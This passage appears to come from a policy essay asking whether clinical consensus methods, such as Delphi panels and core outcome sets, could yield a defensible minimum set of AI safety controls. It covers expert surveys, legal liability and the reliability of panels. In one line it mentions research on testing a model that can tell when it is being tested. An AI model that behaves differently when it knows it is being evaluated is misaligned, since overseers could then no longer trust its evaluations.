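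The American and European panels' apparent disagreement about voluntary action is hard to interpret, because the Europeans were saying what the EU should do, while the Americans were partly saying what they thought could happen in the United States. This problem is worse for outside audits.

### Outside audits, near the top and near the bottom

Nearly everyone in the 2023 survey wanted outside audits of models, and the 76 experts in the 2024 study ranked them near the top of 27 measures. But respondents to the RAND survey rated mandatory audits among the least promising of 11 categories. A standards body could therefore cite experts for or against including outside audits in its minimum set.

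Experts in the first two surveys rated the audit itself, while those in the RAND survey rated a legal requirement to have one. An expert can think, without contradiction, that a thorough audit by competent people would prevent a lot of harm, that Congress will not require one, and that a legal requirement would lead companies to hire the cheapest and least thorough auditor they could find.

The panels also used different criteria. The 2024 experts judged how well a measure would reduce risk, presumably if a company carried it out properly. The RAND participants also considered how feasible measures were given American politics in early 2025, and they thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within the next five to ten years.

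The RAND results give good evidence that compulsion mattered a great deal to the panel's ratings. Voluntary safety standards were one of the two most promising categories, while mandatory safety standards were among the least promising, so the panel is very unlikely to have thought that safety standards were useless in themselves. The other categories at the bottom, mandatory audits and government restrictions, also depend on compulsion, whereas the other top category, incentives to disclose risks, can work without the federal government. Voluntary audits would probably have done much better than mandatory ones if the panel had rated them separately.

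So most of the contrast seems to come from the difference in questions, but perhaps not all of it. RAND's summary describes most categories as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, whereas ThinkTankWeekly reports that the experts found nearly all of them desirable and doubted only that they were feasible. If RAND's description is more accurate, some participants may have thought mandatory audits a bad idea even if Congress were willing to pass them. The panels also had different members, which can change ratings by itself. Someone could settle the matter by asking a single panel separately how much harm a well-run outside audit would prevent and whether a law requiring one is achievable.

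Judgements of feasibility can also go out of date quickly. Less than two years after the RAND survey, six companies told the White House that they would hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Their commitment was voluntary, so the panel may still be right about mandates. But a minimum set that excluded outside audits as infeasible in February 2025 would have left out a control that the largest American developers later accepted.

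### Agreement at a meeting

In May 2026, scientists, companies and officials met in Singapore for two days to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The result was *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Its more than 100 contributors come from 13 countries and include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and staff of several government safety institutes. Few AI safety documents have support from such a wide range of organisations in both China and the West.

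The main report is about what researchers should study, such as how to test a model that can tell when someone is testing it. Its writers say that it is "not a policy document". A companion report comes closer to a list of controls. It gives ten principles for AI agents, which are systems that take actions and don't only produce text:

- least privilege, meaning that an agent has only the access its task requires
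- traceable identity
- auditability
- validated deployment
- adversarial resilience
- multi-agent stability
- runtime assurance
- interruptibility, so that people can stop an agent while it is working
- legibility
- human oversight

The principles draw on contributions from leading developers, academic research and existing governance frameworks. The writers acknowledge that the evidence behind the principles varies considerably, and that those concerning groups of agents are still being researched. The executive summary reports "a high level of expert agreement" on research priorities but gives no numbers, and it describes no vote on the ten principles. This weakens the list as a minimum set, because a regulator that could adopt only seven principles would not know which three the contributors would drop first.

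These projects share some contributors. Stuart Russell, Chris Meserole and Mary Phuong, who contributed in Singapore, also answered the 2023 survey. So did Jessica Newman and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who are both contributing authors on the MIT-led study. Many of that study's contributing authors were on its panel. Elie Alhajjar is an author of both the RAND report and the MIT-led study. Such overlap is natural in a small field, but it makes the projects' agreement weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups.

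### The missing survey

None of these experts set out to choose a minimum set of controls. Ojanen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "very few if any" Delphi studies had dealt with specific mechanisms of AI governance, such as risk mitigation. When Saeri and colleagues published their results in June 2026, a Delphi survey on mitigations was still a proposal, and none seems to have appeared since.

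No team has yet given a panel a list of specific controls, set a threshold in advance, and used the panel's ratings to produce a short list. Most of these steps have been tried separately. Schuett and colleagues assembled a long list of practices, the 2024 researchers asked for combinations, and the MIT-led team showed that more than 200 AI experts will take part in three rounds.

*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) is the closest match in method, but its subject is much narrower. The researchers wanted experts to agree on how to measure privacy in synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones. Following the model used in health research, they wrote a report based on four literature reviews, asked the panel to comment on it, and turned the report's conclusions into statements. The panellists then scored the statements in three rounds, until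 they met a stopping criterion. The project ran from February to November 2024, and every panellist took part in every round.

This is encouraging because it shows that technical experts will follow the procedure to the end. But their task was easier in one important respect, because they had to agree on how to measure one kind of risk and did not have to decide which safeguards a company could do without.

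## The argument for carrying the clinical method over to AI

A "defensible" minimum set of controls can mean one that is supported by evidence, fairly decided, or able to withstand a legal challenge, and a set can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. Suppose a team ran the missing survey and published a minimum set of ten controls. An engineer would ask for evidence that they reduce harm. A small company would ask why it should pay for controls that other companies' employees had voted for. After an accident, a lawyer would ask whether a company that had all ten had been careful enough.

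### Supported by evidence

In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that people who cannot check a claim themselves may believe it because experts agree on it when shared knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. That means ruling out other explanations, such as that the experts are right by luck, share a bias, or have decided to present a united front. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists wrote a consensus report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe levels, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject as their own.

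Miller gives three conditions, each a matter of degree. The first, social calibration, is that the experts share standards of evidence and mean the same things by their main terms. The second, apparent consilience of evidence, is that different kinds of evidence seem to support the agreed view and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. The third is social diversity, which includes diversity of financial interests. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. Several kinds of study support it, but tobacco companies turn out to have helped pay for all of them.

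A varied panel can still be wrong if different influences push its members towards the same mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers and dismissed the correct theory that bacteria caused them. Miller finds several separate reasons for this. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies had little interest in replacing long-term antacids with a single course of antibiotics.

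The AI surveys so far do poorly on calibration. A poll is a standard example of agreement that may be accidental, since respondents may understand a question differently and a new wording could change the result. Some of those who endorsed outside audits in 2023 may have had in mind a week of testing, and others a year of full access to the company. A Delphi survey can do better if participants see one another's reasons. If they see only scores, an expert who moves from 5 to 8 because most others chose 8 adds to the agreement without adding evidence.

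The evidence is also unsettled. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write that rapid change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus. A panel could still choose the right controls. But on Miller's account, when a consensus doesn't meet the conditions, the agreement adds nothing to the reasons the experts already had, so a regulator should look at the evidence for each control and give no extra weight to the vote.

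### Fairly decided

Experts can disagree about a control even when they agree on the evidence. Two experts may accept the same estimate of how much a filter reduces risk and still disagree about whether that is worth the nuisance to honest users. Health services face similar disputes when they decide which treatments to pay for. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed accountability for reasonableness, a framework for such decisions. According to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, its premise is that people find it easier to agree on a fair process than on principles.

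*Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* describes the framework's four conditions. The table compares the clinical procedure and the White House Accord on each condition.

| Condition | What it requires | Clinical procedure | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The public can see the decision and the reasons for it | Good: published protocol and full reporting of each stage | Public text, but no published reasons for its contents |
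| Relevance | The reasons are ones that fair-minded people can accept as relevant | Partial: many groups take part, but a score needs no reason | No published reasons to assess |
| Appeal | People can challenge the decision and have it revised | Not among the eleven COS-STAD standards | None reported |
| Enforcement | Someone makes sure that the other three conditions hold | Voluntary: outsiders can check a team's work, but nobody has to | None reported |

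The clinical procedure does much better than the Accord, but it has no formal appeal process. That matters more for controls that a company must pay for than for an outcome set, which researchers can ignore with little consequence. A team could add an appeal process fairly easily by publishing a draft with its reasons and answering objections from anyone who would have to comply.

Real institutions often fall short of these conditions. *How Are New Vaccines Prioritized in Low-Income Countries?*, a case study of two vaccines in Uganda, found that the process for prioritizing them did not fully meet any of the four. There was no explicit way to appeal, and people who objected could apparently complain only through the media.

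A fair process can also produce a useless list. *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level* examined 16 evaluations of how health institutions set priorities. Eleven assessed only the procedure, two only the consequences, and three both. Supporters of a minimum set will also be tempted to assess only the procedure, because it is far easier to show that a panel followed its protocol than that fewer people came to harm.

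### Able to withstand a legal challenge

American courts do not accept an industry's usual practice as proof that a company took enough care. The best-known ruling, reproduced in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* (1932), concerns two tugs that lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so both missed a forecast that would have sent them to shelter. Only one company in the coastal trade supplied its tugs with radios. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and gave the barges a great deal of protection.

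Hand's case was easier than this passage suggests, since he also found that the trade had no settled custom on radios. But other courts have gone at least as far. In 1974, Washington's highest court held eye doctors negligent for not giving a routine glaucoma test to a patient under 40, although standard practice in their profession did not require one. In 2013, a federal appeals court repeated that even formal industry standards do not settle whether a company was negligent.

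A company with all ten controls could therefore still lose in court if it had ignored an eleventh that was cheap and effective. Following the set would still help. Fryc explains in *Incentives or Obligations?* that courts accept voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable care and, when deciding on punitive damages, usually treat companies that follow them more favorably. Exceptions include a manufacturer that resisted safer designs to save money and a company that knew about a remaining risk and did nothing. A published vote could also help an injured person's case. If 68% of the panel had rated an omitted control as critical, that person's lawyer would probably quote the figure.

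A legislature can offer firmer protection through a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from some liability if it follows a recognised framework. Texas has two such rules. The first, in Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It covers a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a risk profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or another recognised framework. It applies only to cases that the attorney general brings under that law, so it would not protect the company from an ordinary negligence claim.

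The second Texas law comes closer to rewarding a minimum set. Under the Texas Legislature's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025), a business with fewer than 250 employees avoids exemplary damages, which are meant to punish, if it had a suitable security programme when a data breach occurred. A business with fewer than 20 employees needs only simple measures such as password policies and staff training. One with 20 to 99 needs the basic tier of a list from the Center for Internet Security, and a larger one needs a full framework. Victims can still sue for their actual losses. In *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches*, the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon considers the law of limited help and expects disputes about what the two lower tiers require.

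Safe harbours can also be withdrawn. Colorado's 2024 AI law included a defence for companies that followed a recognised risk framework, but the state replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), the new law drops the defence, the duty of reasonable care and the compulsory risk-management programme.

Under the Texas AI law, a framework that does not come from NIST qualifies only if it is "nationally or internationally recognized", regardless of how its writers chose its contents. Even a very well-run panel's list would probably not give companies this kind of protection until a standards body or regulator adopted it.

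### The argument in five premises

The case for using the clinical method can be put as follows:

1. Another panel following the same procedure would choose much the same set.
2. The controls that panels agree on tend to reduce harm.
3. The make-up of the panel does not decide the result.
4. The few controls chosen keep most of the protection of the full list.
5. AI deployment is like clinical research in the respects that matter.

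If all five are true, a panel that follows the clinical method can give AI a defensible minimum set.

Fairness depends mainly on whether a different panel would have chosen the same controls. If a second panel, or developers and affected users, would have chosen a different ten, a company could reasonably ask why this list binds it. The engineer cares more about whether the controls reduce harm and whether the short list protects nearly as well as the long one. A judge who reasoned like Hand would too, since Hand asked what the missing radio would have cost and what it would have prevented.

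Researchers can test the first four premises, and much of the relevant research comes from medicine. The fifth premise determines how well that research applies to AI. If the fifth is false, the clinical method might still work for AI controls, but its supporters would need evidence from AI or from a field more like AI than medicine is.

Clinical research and AI safety both have more candidate items than anyone could adopt, and neither has a single authority that everyone obeys. In both fields, the people affected want different things, and outsiders need a common minimum to compare one trial or company with another. But the method also relies on less obvious features of clinical research. Panel members can usually answer the question they are asked, the answer stays true for years, publishing it does no damage, and people can correct a mistake later. AI differs in each of these respects,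 though the differences affect some controls much more than others.

### What to measure and what protects

A core outcome set lists things to measure, while a minimum set of controls lists things to do. When the mother of a premature baby scores pain as critical, she is saying how much it matters to her, and she is the best authority on that. But a security engineer who scores an output filter as critical is making a prediction, possibly a wrong one, that it will stop people from getting dangerous answers. The record of consensus methods in choosing outcomes is therefore weak evidence of how well they would work for choosing controls.

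The method is also less well tested in medicine than its popularity suggests. In *Core outcome sets are valuable, but methodological evidence can improve robustness*, Beune, Ganzevoort and Gordijn (2020) point out that parts of the method rest on agreement among researchers rather than proof. Nobody has established how many participants a panel can lose before the result suffers, or what share of its members should be lay people. That share has ranged from 4% to 50%. In the project they discuss, 37% of participants dropped out during the survey. The final meeting then considered 47 outcomes and chose 22, four of which were newly introduced. Beune and colleagues still consider the methods valid and valuable.

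The best reply to the objection is that doctors use the same methods to produce standards of care. Guideline writers run Delphi surveys, and RAND/UCLA panels judge the effects of treatments. The RAND/UCLA method is therefore a better model for AI than the core outcome set. But its panellists work from a review of the medical evidence, and a panel on AI controls would have much less evidence to work from.

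Organisers could also split the question so that each group of participants answers a part it knows something about. Affected users and the public could rate which harms matter most, and technical specialists could then judge which controls prevent those harms.

The objection hardly applies to controls that are themselves ways of measuring, such as pre-release tests and incident reports. The core outcome set is an almost exact model for these controls. Developers could all run the same few tests and report the same kinds of incident, much as arthritis trials report the same outcomes, and outsiders could then compare the developers. Such comparisons would be useful even if nobody had yet shown that reporting prevents harm.

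### Attackers who can read the list

Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a cyberattack can read a minimum set, see which controls every deployer has, and practise getting past them. He can also see what the panel left out, and so what a company that does only the minimum will lack. Experts who rate a control mostly know how well it works against today's attackers, who will try something else once every company has it. Cancer specialists don't have this problem when they publish a list of outcomes, because tumours do not change in response to the list. Even bacteria, which evolve resistance to drugs, do not adapt to the text of a guideline.

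One reply is that a public list doesn't have to reveal anything useful to attackers. If the set requires companies to filter outputs and have outsiders attack the filter every three months, an attacker learns little he wouldn't have guessed, and each company can keep secret how its filter works.

Cybersecurity specialists also face attackers who can read their lists, and they publish them anyway. The Texas cybersecurity law names nine frameworks, including ones from NIST and the Center for Internet Security, that hackers can study as easily as their targets can. This doesn't prove that the lists work, but it suggests that AI deployment resembles cybersecurity more than it resembles clinical research, so evidence about cybersecurity's short lists should count for more.

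Many harms also involve no attacker. A model may give a patient the wrong dose, or an agent may delete a company's files by mistake. The comparison with medicine is much stronger for controls against such accidents, because no opponent adapts to them.

The objection is serious for controls against deliberate misuse, and it limits what a panel can sensibly agree on. A panel can agree that companies should keep testing their filters against new attacks, but it cannot safely agree that a particular filter or pass mark is good enough, because that may stop being true soon after publication.

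### Models that change within months

The neonatal project published its plan in 2017 and its core outcome set in 2019. The delay probably did little harm, since premature babies faced much the same dangers in 2019 as in 2017. An AI panel that took two years would end up rating controls for models that few people still used. Even the synthetic data project, which had a narrow subject, took most of a year. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar problem with existing standards for managing AI risk, most of which experts developed for narrow AI systems before general-purpose models arrived.

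Slow adoption adds to the delay. The Texas cybersecurity law gives businesses at least a year to comply with the new version when one of its recognised frameworks changes. That is reasonable for a small firm's password rules, but AI changes a lot in a year.

Organisers can work faster than the neonatal team did. A Delphi survey can take only weeks if the panel already exists and the list is short, and a standing panel could re-rate only the controls with new evidence. Controls also go out of date at different speeds. Limits on which employees can copy a model's weights and a duty to report serious incidents make sense whatever the model can do. Tests for dangerous capabilities and filters against known tricks go out of date much sooner.

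A panel could make its list last longer by describing what each control must achieve and leaving out how, but the requirements might then be too vague to enforce. A requirement for "appropriate filtering" could stay on the list for a decade because almost any filter would satisfy it. Auditors would have little basis for failing anyone, and the panellists who voted for it might not have agreed on anything definite, which is the calibration problem again. More precise wording would reduce these problems, but the panel would have to meet again sooner to update it.

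Companies have a legal reason to adopt new safeguards before a panel next updates its list. If the panel settled its list in January and a cheap, effective safeguard appeared in June, the reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that a company could be negligent for not adopting it, even if the company had everything on the list.

### Rare harms that may be very large

Most outcomes in a core set are common enough that trials can count them, and a mistake in the set does limited damage. Rheumatologists left out fatigue, realised the mistake and added it a few years later. But a panel that leaves out the one control that would have prevented an AI catastrophe may not get a chance to correct its set.

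The usual consensus threshold makes this mistake more likely, because it depends only on how many people think a control is critical, not on how much harm the control might prevent. Suppose one control prevents an accident that has a 50% chance of happening each year and would kill ten people, so it saves five lives a year on average. A second control prevents a disaster that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would kill a million people, so it saves 100. If 90% of the panel rate the first control 7 to 9, but only 60% rate the second that high because the others find the danger far-fetched, a 70% threshold keeps the first and drops the second, which would save twenty times as many lives on average.

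Organisers can reduce this problem by asking for probability and severity separately, as the MIT-led team did. They can also set a lower threshold for controls against catastrophes, so that a control goes to a full discussion if, say, a quarter of the relevant specialists call it critical. The neonatal team did something similar when it sent outcomes to its final meeting if a single stakeholder group had strongly supported them.

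They can also write different sets of controls for different classes of deployer. A frontier developer needs to guard its model's weights, but a firm that builds a recipe app on somebody else's model has no weights to guard. Classifying deployers by their model's capabilities would be better than classifying them by number of employees, as Texas does with businesses, because a small company can release a dangerous model.

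None of this makes the experts' estimates more accurate. A surgeon who underestimates a common complication will soon see it in her own patients more often than she expected. An expert who puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, when it is really 1 in 100, will most likely see nothing for decades and take this as confirmation. Medical panels' success with common conditions is therefore little reason to trust an AI panel on disasters that have never happened. If a control against such disasters gets a low score, that should prompt a closer look at the reasons for the score but should not be enough to remove the control.

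## Whether a second panel would choose the same set

A company that has to follow one panel's list can reasonably ask whether another panel would have written a different one. This is a question about reliability, which is whether repeating the procedure or using another panel gives the same set. Reliability is separate from validity, which is whether the chosen items serve their purpose, in this case reducing harm from AI. Almost any panel of doctors in 1970 would have blamed peptic ulcers on stomach acid, so their verdict would have been reliable but not valid.

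Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have usually changed one part of the procedure and kept the rest the same. The easiest part to change is the rule for counting the votes, since nobody has to vote again.

### Nine rules for the same votes

Webbe and colleagues applied nine consensus thresholds from published Delphi surveys to the final scores of two projects. One was the neonatal survey, which had 114 outcomes. The other had 87 outcomes and concerned gastroschisis, a birth defect in which the baby's bowel is outside the body.

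| Rule for including an outcome | Gastroschisis: outcomes passing (match score) | Neonatal: outcomes passing (match score) |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% of participants score it above 7 | 7 (0.32) | 5 (0.42) |
| Over 70% of each group score it 7–9, under 15% of each group 1–3 | 18 (0.46) | 15 (0.88) |
| As above, but 90% in any one group can replace 70% in each | 27 (0.34) | 20 (0.92) |
| Over 75% of participants score it 7–9 | 25 (0.51) | 21 (0.91) |
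| Mean above 7 in every group | 26 (0.49) | 24 (0.88) |
| Over 70% of participants score it 7–9, under 15% score it 1–3 | 27 (0.62) | 24 (0.88) |
| Over 60% score it 7–9 in three groups out of four | 33 (0.54) | 29 (0.83) |
| Over 80% of participants score it 6–9 | 39 (0.46) | 44 (0.69) |
| Median of 7–9 in every group | 39 (0.60) | 44 (0.69) |

The lists range from 5 outcomes to 44. Even rules that sound alike can give quite different results. For example, 24 neonatal outcomes had the support of 70% of all participants, but only 15 had the support of 70% of each group. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 surveys and found that 81% defined consensus as a percentage of agreement. Surveys that use this definition can still differ in what percentage they require and whose votes they count.

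The match score in the table is Youden's index, which doctors use to judge diagnostic tests. Here it is the share of core outcomes that pass a rule minus the share of other outcomes that pass. A perfect match scores 1, and a random choice scores about 0. Under the rule the neonatal team used, 11 of the 12 core outcomes (92%) and 4 of the 102 others (4%) passed, so the score is 0.88.

Scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.92. The rule with the best score in the neonatal survey had nearly the worst in the gastroschisis survey, so it would be hard to recommend any of the nine rules on this evidence. The index also favors long lists. A neonatal list of 44 outcomes that includes all twelve core outcomes scores 0.69, while a list of five that are all core outcomes scores 0.42, even though someone who wants a minimum set might well prefer the shorter list.

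Webbe and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem. They had to treat each project's final set as the right answer, even though the same survey had helped produce it. The index therefore measures how well a rule predicts what the team chose, not which outcomes matter most.

The ranking method made much less difference. Webbe and colleagues ranked the outcomes by mean score, by median score and by the share of participants who scored them 7 or higher, and every pair of rankings correlated above 0.9. The rankings were most similar for outcomes at the top and least similar for those in the middle. An outcome could move by about 20 places between the median and mean rankings.

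The final meeting may matter more than any of this. The gastroschisis figures imply that only three of the eight outcomes with the highest mean scores made the final set of eight. Even if a second survey produced almost the same scores, a second meeting could choose a different set.

The choice of rating scale can have a similar effect. In *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, 80 German patients awaiting knee replacement rated the same 19 treatment goals on three scales. At a threshold of 75%, 14 goals passed on the three-point scale, 6 on the five-point scale and 15 on the nine-point scale. The results differed partly because the researchers counted more points as agreement on some scales than on others. The choice of scale and threshold is just as arbitrary when it is made in advance.

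### Redrawing a panel from one pool

To test how much the choice of participants matters, Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024), in *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, reused the first-round scores from three large surveys. Two were about how to report clinical trials, with 175 and 333 participants, and the third was about outcomes in burn care, with 553. They drew 1,000 random panels from each survey at each of several panel sizes, returning each person to the pool before drawing the next person. They then counted how many items had the same median score in the small panel as in the full survey.

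About 68% of the medians matched with 20 participants, 76% with 40, and 81% with 60, though one of the three surveys needed 80 participants to reach that level. Doubling the panel from 80 to 160 added only about three percentage points.

Comparing medians does not quite test whether two panels would choose the same items. An item whose median falls from 9 to 8 fails this test, although it would probably pass the usual threshold both times. An item can also keep a median of 7 while its support falls from 72% to 66%, which would remove it from the list.

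Manyara and colleagues therefore also counted the items that reached consensus. On average, about 69% did so in panels of 20 and 68% in panels of 500, but individual small panels varied widely. In the burn survey, which had 88 items, the middle half of the 20-person panels produced lists that differed in length by up to 13 items. For 250-person panels, the difference was up to about five. Two lists of the same length can also contain different items, so these counts probably understate the disagreement.

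By this measure, the RAND and European panels on AI policy were small, and the MIT-led panel did better.

Even the larger figures show only what happens when researchers redraw a panel from people who had already agreed to take part. If the organisers recruited mainly through one professional association, every redrawn panel will share that association's outlook. Panellists also give their first-round scores before seeing anyone else's answers, so researchers have to run more than one panel to learn what happens after feedback.

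### Panels that ran side by side

In *Conducting Online Expert panels*, Khodyakov, Hempel and colleagues (2011) ran four online expert panels at once on the meaning of "continuous quality improvement", a label hospitals give to many different programmes. They contacted 259 professionals, and 119 agreed to take part. The team divided them at random into two panels of about 20 and two of about 40, with a similar mix of researchers and practitioners in each. Over three weeks, participants rated eleven possible features of the definition, discussed the results anonymously with their own panel, and rated the features again. A feature counted as important if more than two-thirds of a panel rated it above 3 out of 5.

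All four panels reached the same verdict on five of the eleven features, accepting three and rejecting two. Kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when panels agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.36 overall, 0.38 for the two large panels and 0.24 for the two small ones. Khodyakov and colleagues had decided that anything above 0.2 would be acceptable, but that is a low threshold for a list that companies would have to pay to follow.

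Some of the disagreement depended on single votes. Only ten people finished in each small panel, and one panel rejected two features that six of its ten members had supported. The other three panels accepted both. One more vote for each feature would have raised the number of unanimous verdicts from five to seven.

Discussion brought people within each panel closer together in 36 of 43 comparisons, but it did not bring the panels closer to one another. The panels agreed on seven features before the discussion and only five afterwards. With eleven features, this drop could easily be chance, but participants saw only their own panel's scores and comments, so they may have moved towards their own panel's majority. High agreement at the end of a Delphi survey is therefore weak evidence that another panel would agree.

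An older experiment tested the RAND/UCLA method, which is a closer model for choosing controls. *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse* (Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues, 1998) applied the method to hysterectomy and to coronary revascularisation, which restores the blood supply to the heart. For each procedure, three panels of nine experts independently rated the same cases.

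| Judgement | Agreement between panels | Kappa for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Heart procedure is inappropriate | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Heart procedure is necessary | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate | 70–88% | 0.51 |

The percentages look better than the kappas because panels can often agree by chance when one answer is rare. If two panels each labelled 5% of cases inappropriate at random, they would agree on about 90% of cases. The remaining disagreement had a large effect when Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's criteria to real patients. The proportion of procedures classed as inappropriate varied by 100%, which presumably means twice as many under one panel's criteria as under another's. The proportion classed as necessary varied by only 20%.

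This is fairly good news for a minimum set, since "necessary" is the judgement closest to a minimum requirement. But the researchers did not test that judgement for hysterectomy, on which the panels agreed less. They concluded that the method was "far from perfect" and that doctors should not rely on the criteria alone to decide how to treat individual patients.

Both experiments still drew their parallel panels from a single list of people. The COVID-19 pandemic provided a rougher test with separately recruited panels. Four teams registered projects in February and March 2020 to choose core outcomes for the disease, according to the COMET Initiative's *Core outcome set developers’ response to COVID-19 (April 2021)*. One worked for the World Health Organization, two were in China and one was in Australia.

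The teams' lists looked very different. *Core Outcomes Set for Trials in People With Coronavirus Disease 2019*, from the Australian-led project, has five outcomes: death, respiratory failure, multiple organ failure, shortness of breath and recovery. *Core Outcome Set for Clinical Trials of COVID-19*, from one of the Chinese teams, has a much longer list that includes viral load, temperature, lung scans and several blood tests. Only two outcomes were in all four sets, death and the need for help with breathing, as Fally, Mathioudakis and colleagues (2021) report in *Outcomes assessed in therapeutic randomised controlled trials in hospitalised patients with COVID-19*.

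The teams differed in scope, methods and participants, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of recruiting new people. It may still be a realistic guide to what would happen if several organisations each drew up a minimum set of AI controls. Their lists would probably share a few obvious items and differ on much of the rest, unless many of the same experts sat on several panels.

### Long questionnaires and people who leave

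An AI panel would probably start with a long list, and surveys with longer lists tend to get lower response rates. Gargon, Crew and colleagues (2019), in *Higher number of items associated with significantly lower response rates*, examined 31 Delphi surveys for core outcome sets. Across the surveys, 45% to 100% of the people invited to the second round of voting completed it, compared with 24% to 94% in panels of patients and the public.

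For every ten extra items, the response rate was 1.4 percentage points lower on average, so a survey of 150 controls might have a rate 14 points lower than a survey of 50. The rate was also 0.8 points lower for every ten extra panel members, but this drop is small compared with the stability that larger panels bring. If 80% of a 20-person panel would respond, about 75% of an 80-person panel would, which leaves 60 people instead of 16. The number of rounds made no clear difference to the response rate. These are associations across surveys, and the longer surveys may have differed in other ways.

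If one panel loses its dissenters, a second panel that keeps them may reach a different result. Even among those who stay, Schifano and Niederberger warn, some may side with the majority just to end the survey. A tired panel could then look more united, and its list more settled, than its members' real opinions justify.

The order of the questions also matters. In *Impact of question order on prioritisation of outcomes*, Brookes, Chalmers and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned patients and health professionals to one of two versions of a survey on surgery for oesophageal cancer. Both had the same 68 items, but one began with clinical outcomes, such as complications, and the other with outcomes that patients report themselves, such as quality of life.

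Sixteen items (24%) passed in one version but not in the other. Any two groups of this size would disagree about some items by chance, but of the 14 patient-reported outcomes that passed in only one version, 13 passed in the version that put them last. Patients rated clinical outcomes very highly in both versions, and Brookes and colleagues think that those who saw them first then rated the rest highly to be consistent. Order also affected whether professionals replied. Before any reminders, 83% of those sent the version that began with patient-reported outcomes returned it, compared with 52% for the other.

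An AI survey that opened with controls against biological weapons might have the same effect on the ratings of everything after them. Brookes and colleagues suggest giving participants the questions in different orders and combining the answers, which is easy to do online.

### Where the list is cut

Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, show that a short list can be unstable even when the full ranking is stable. They used scores that 91 experts had given to 205 ideas for research on newborn health. Like Manyara and colleagues, they drew random panels from these experts and compared each panel's ranking with the original. With 45 experts, the typical correlation across all 205 ideas was 0.95. But with 55 experts, only 15 of the original top 20 ideas were typically still in the top 20, and with 90 experts, only 16 were. However,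 researchers, non-researchers, experts in rich countries and experts in poorer countries all ranked the same idea first.

Simple probability explains much of this. Suppose the organisers draw a 50-person panel at random from a very large pool of experts, and a control passes if at least 35 members rate it as critical. The table shows what would happen at different levels of support in the pool.

| Support in the whole pool | Chance that one panel passes the control | Chance that two panels disagree |
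|---|---|---|
| 90% | Over 99% | Under 1% |
| 80% | 97% | 6% |
| 75% | 84% | 27% |
| 70% | 57% | 49% |
| 65% | 28% | 40% |
| 60% | 10% | 17% |

Two panels will nearly always agree about a control that 90% of experts support, or one that hardly any support. Similarly, in the MIT-led survey, most ratings that put developers' responsibility near the top of the scale met the consensus threshold. But two panels are almost as likely to disagree as to agree about a control that about 70% of experts support, because that is close to the threshold.

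A second panel is more likely to choose the same set if few controls score close to the cutoff. If ten controls have over 90% support and the next has 40%, almost any panel will choose the same ten. Medical surveys rarely produce such a gap, and scores tend to cluster in the middle of the ranking. Organisers could wait until after the vote and place the cutoff at a gap, but then they would not be fixing the rule in advance.

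For AI, the crowding may be worse near the top. Nearly everyone in the 2023 survey of AI experts supported many of the practices, so a list of only ten would have had to leave some of those out. The seven practices with 98% support would probably make most panels' lists, but the last three places would have depended on very small differences in support, and one person's answer could change a practice's support by two percentage points.

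## Whether what experts agree on turns out to work

Every panel could choose the same ten controls and still be wrong about what those controls do, in which case the list would not be valid. A list has face validity if it looks right to people who know the field, and content validity if it covers everything important in the subject. The early outcome set for rheumatoid arthritis looked right to the specialists who wrote it, but it omitted fatigue, so its content validity was poor. A list has predictive validity if it predicts results. For a minimum set of controls, this would mean that companies that adopt it cause less harm than they otherwise would have.

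A Delphi survey gives a list face validity almost automatically, because the panel selects the items that look right to most of its members. It can improve content validity if the panel is varied and its members can add items. But the procedure doesn't test predictive validity, and agreement can grow without new evidence. Schifano and Niederberger cite an experiment in which participants were more likely to move towards the group's view if they saw that over 75% of the group already agreed.

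### Questions with known answers

Researchers can test group judgement by asking questions whose answers they can check. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (Fretheim, Schünemann and Oxman, 2006), written for the World Health Organization, summarises a review of such experiments. Some groups had to agree on a fact that nobody present knew exactly, such as the diameter of Jupiter. Others ranked items by how useful they would be for survival on the moon, and researchers compared their rankings with those of experts.

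The review covered 16 studies that compared the nominal group technique with informal discussion, 11 that compared Delphi surveys with informal discussion, and seven that compared the two formal methods with each other. Formal methods generally did as well as informal ones or better. The reviewers could not tell which formal method was best, partly because studies ran the same method in different ways. They found no comparative studies of consensus conferences.

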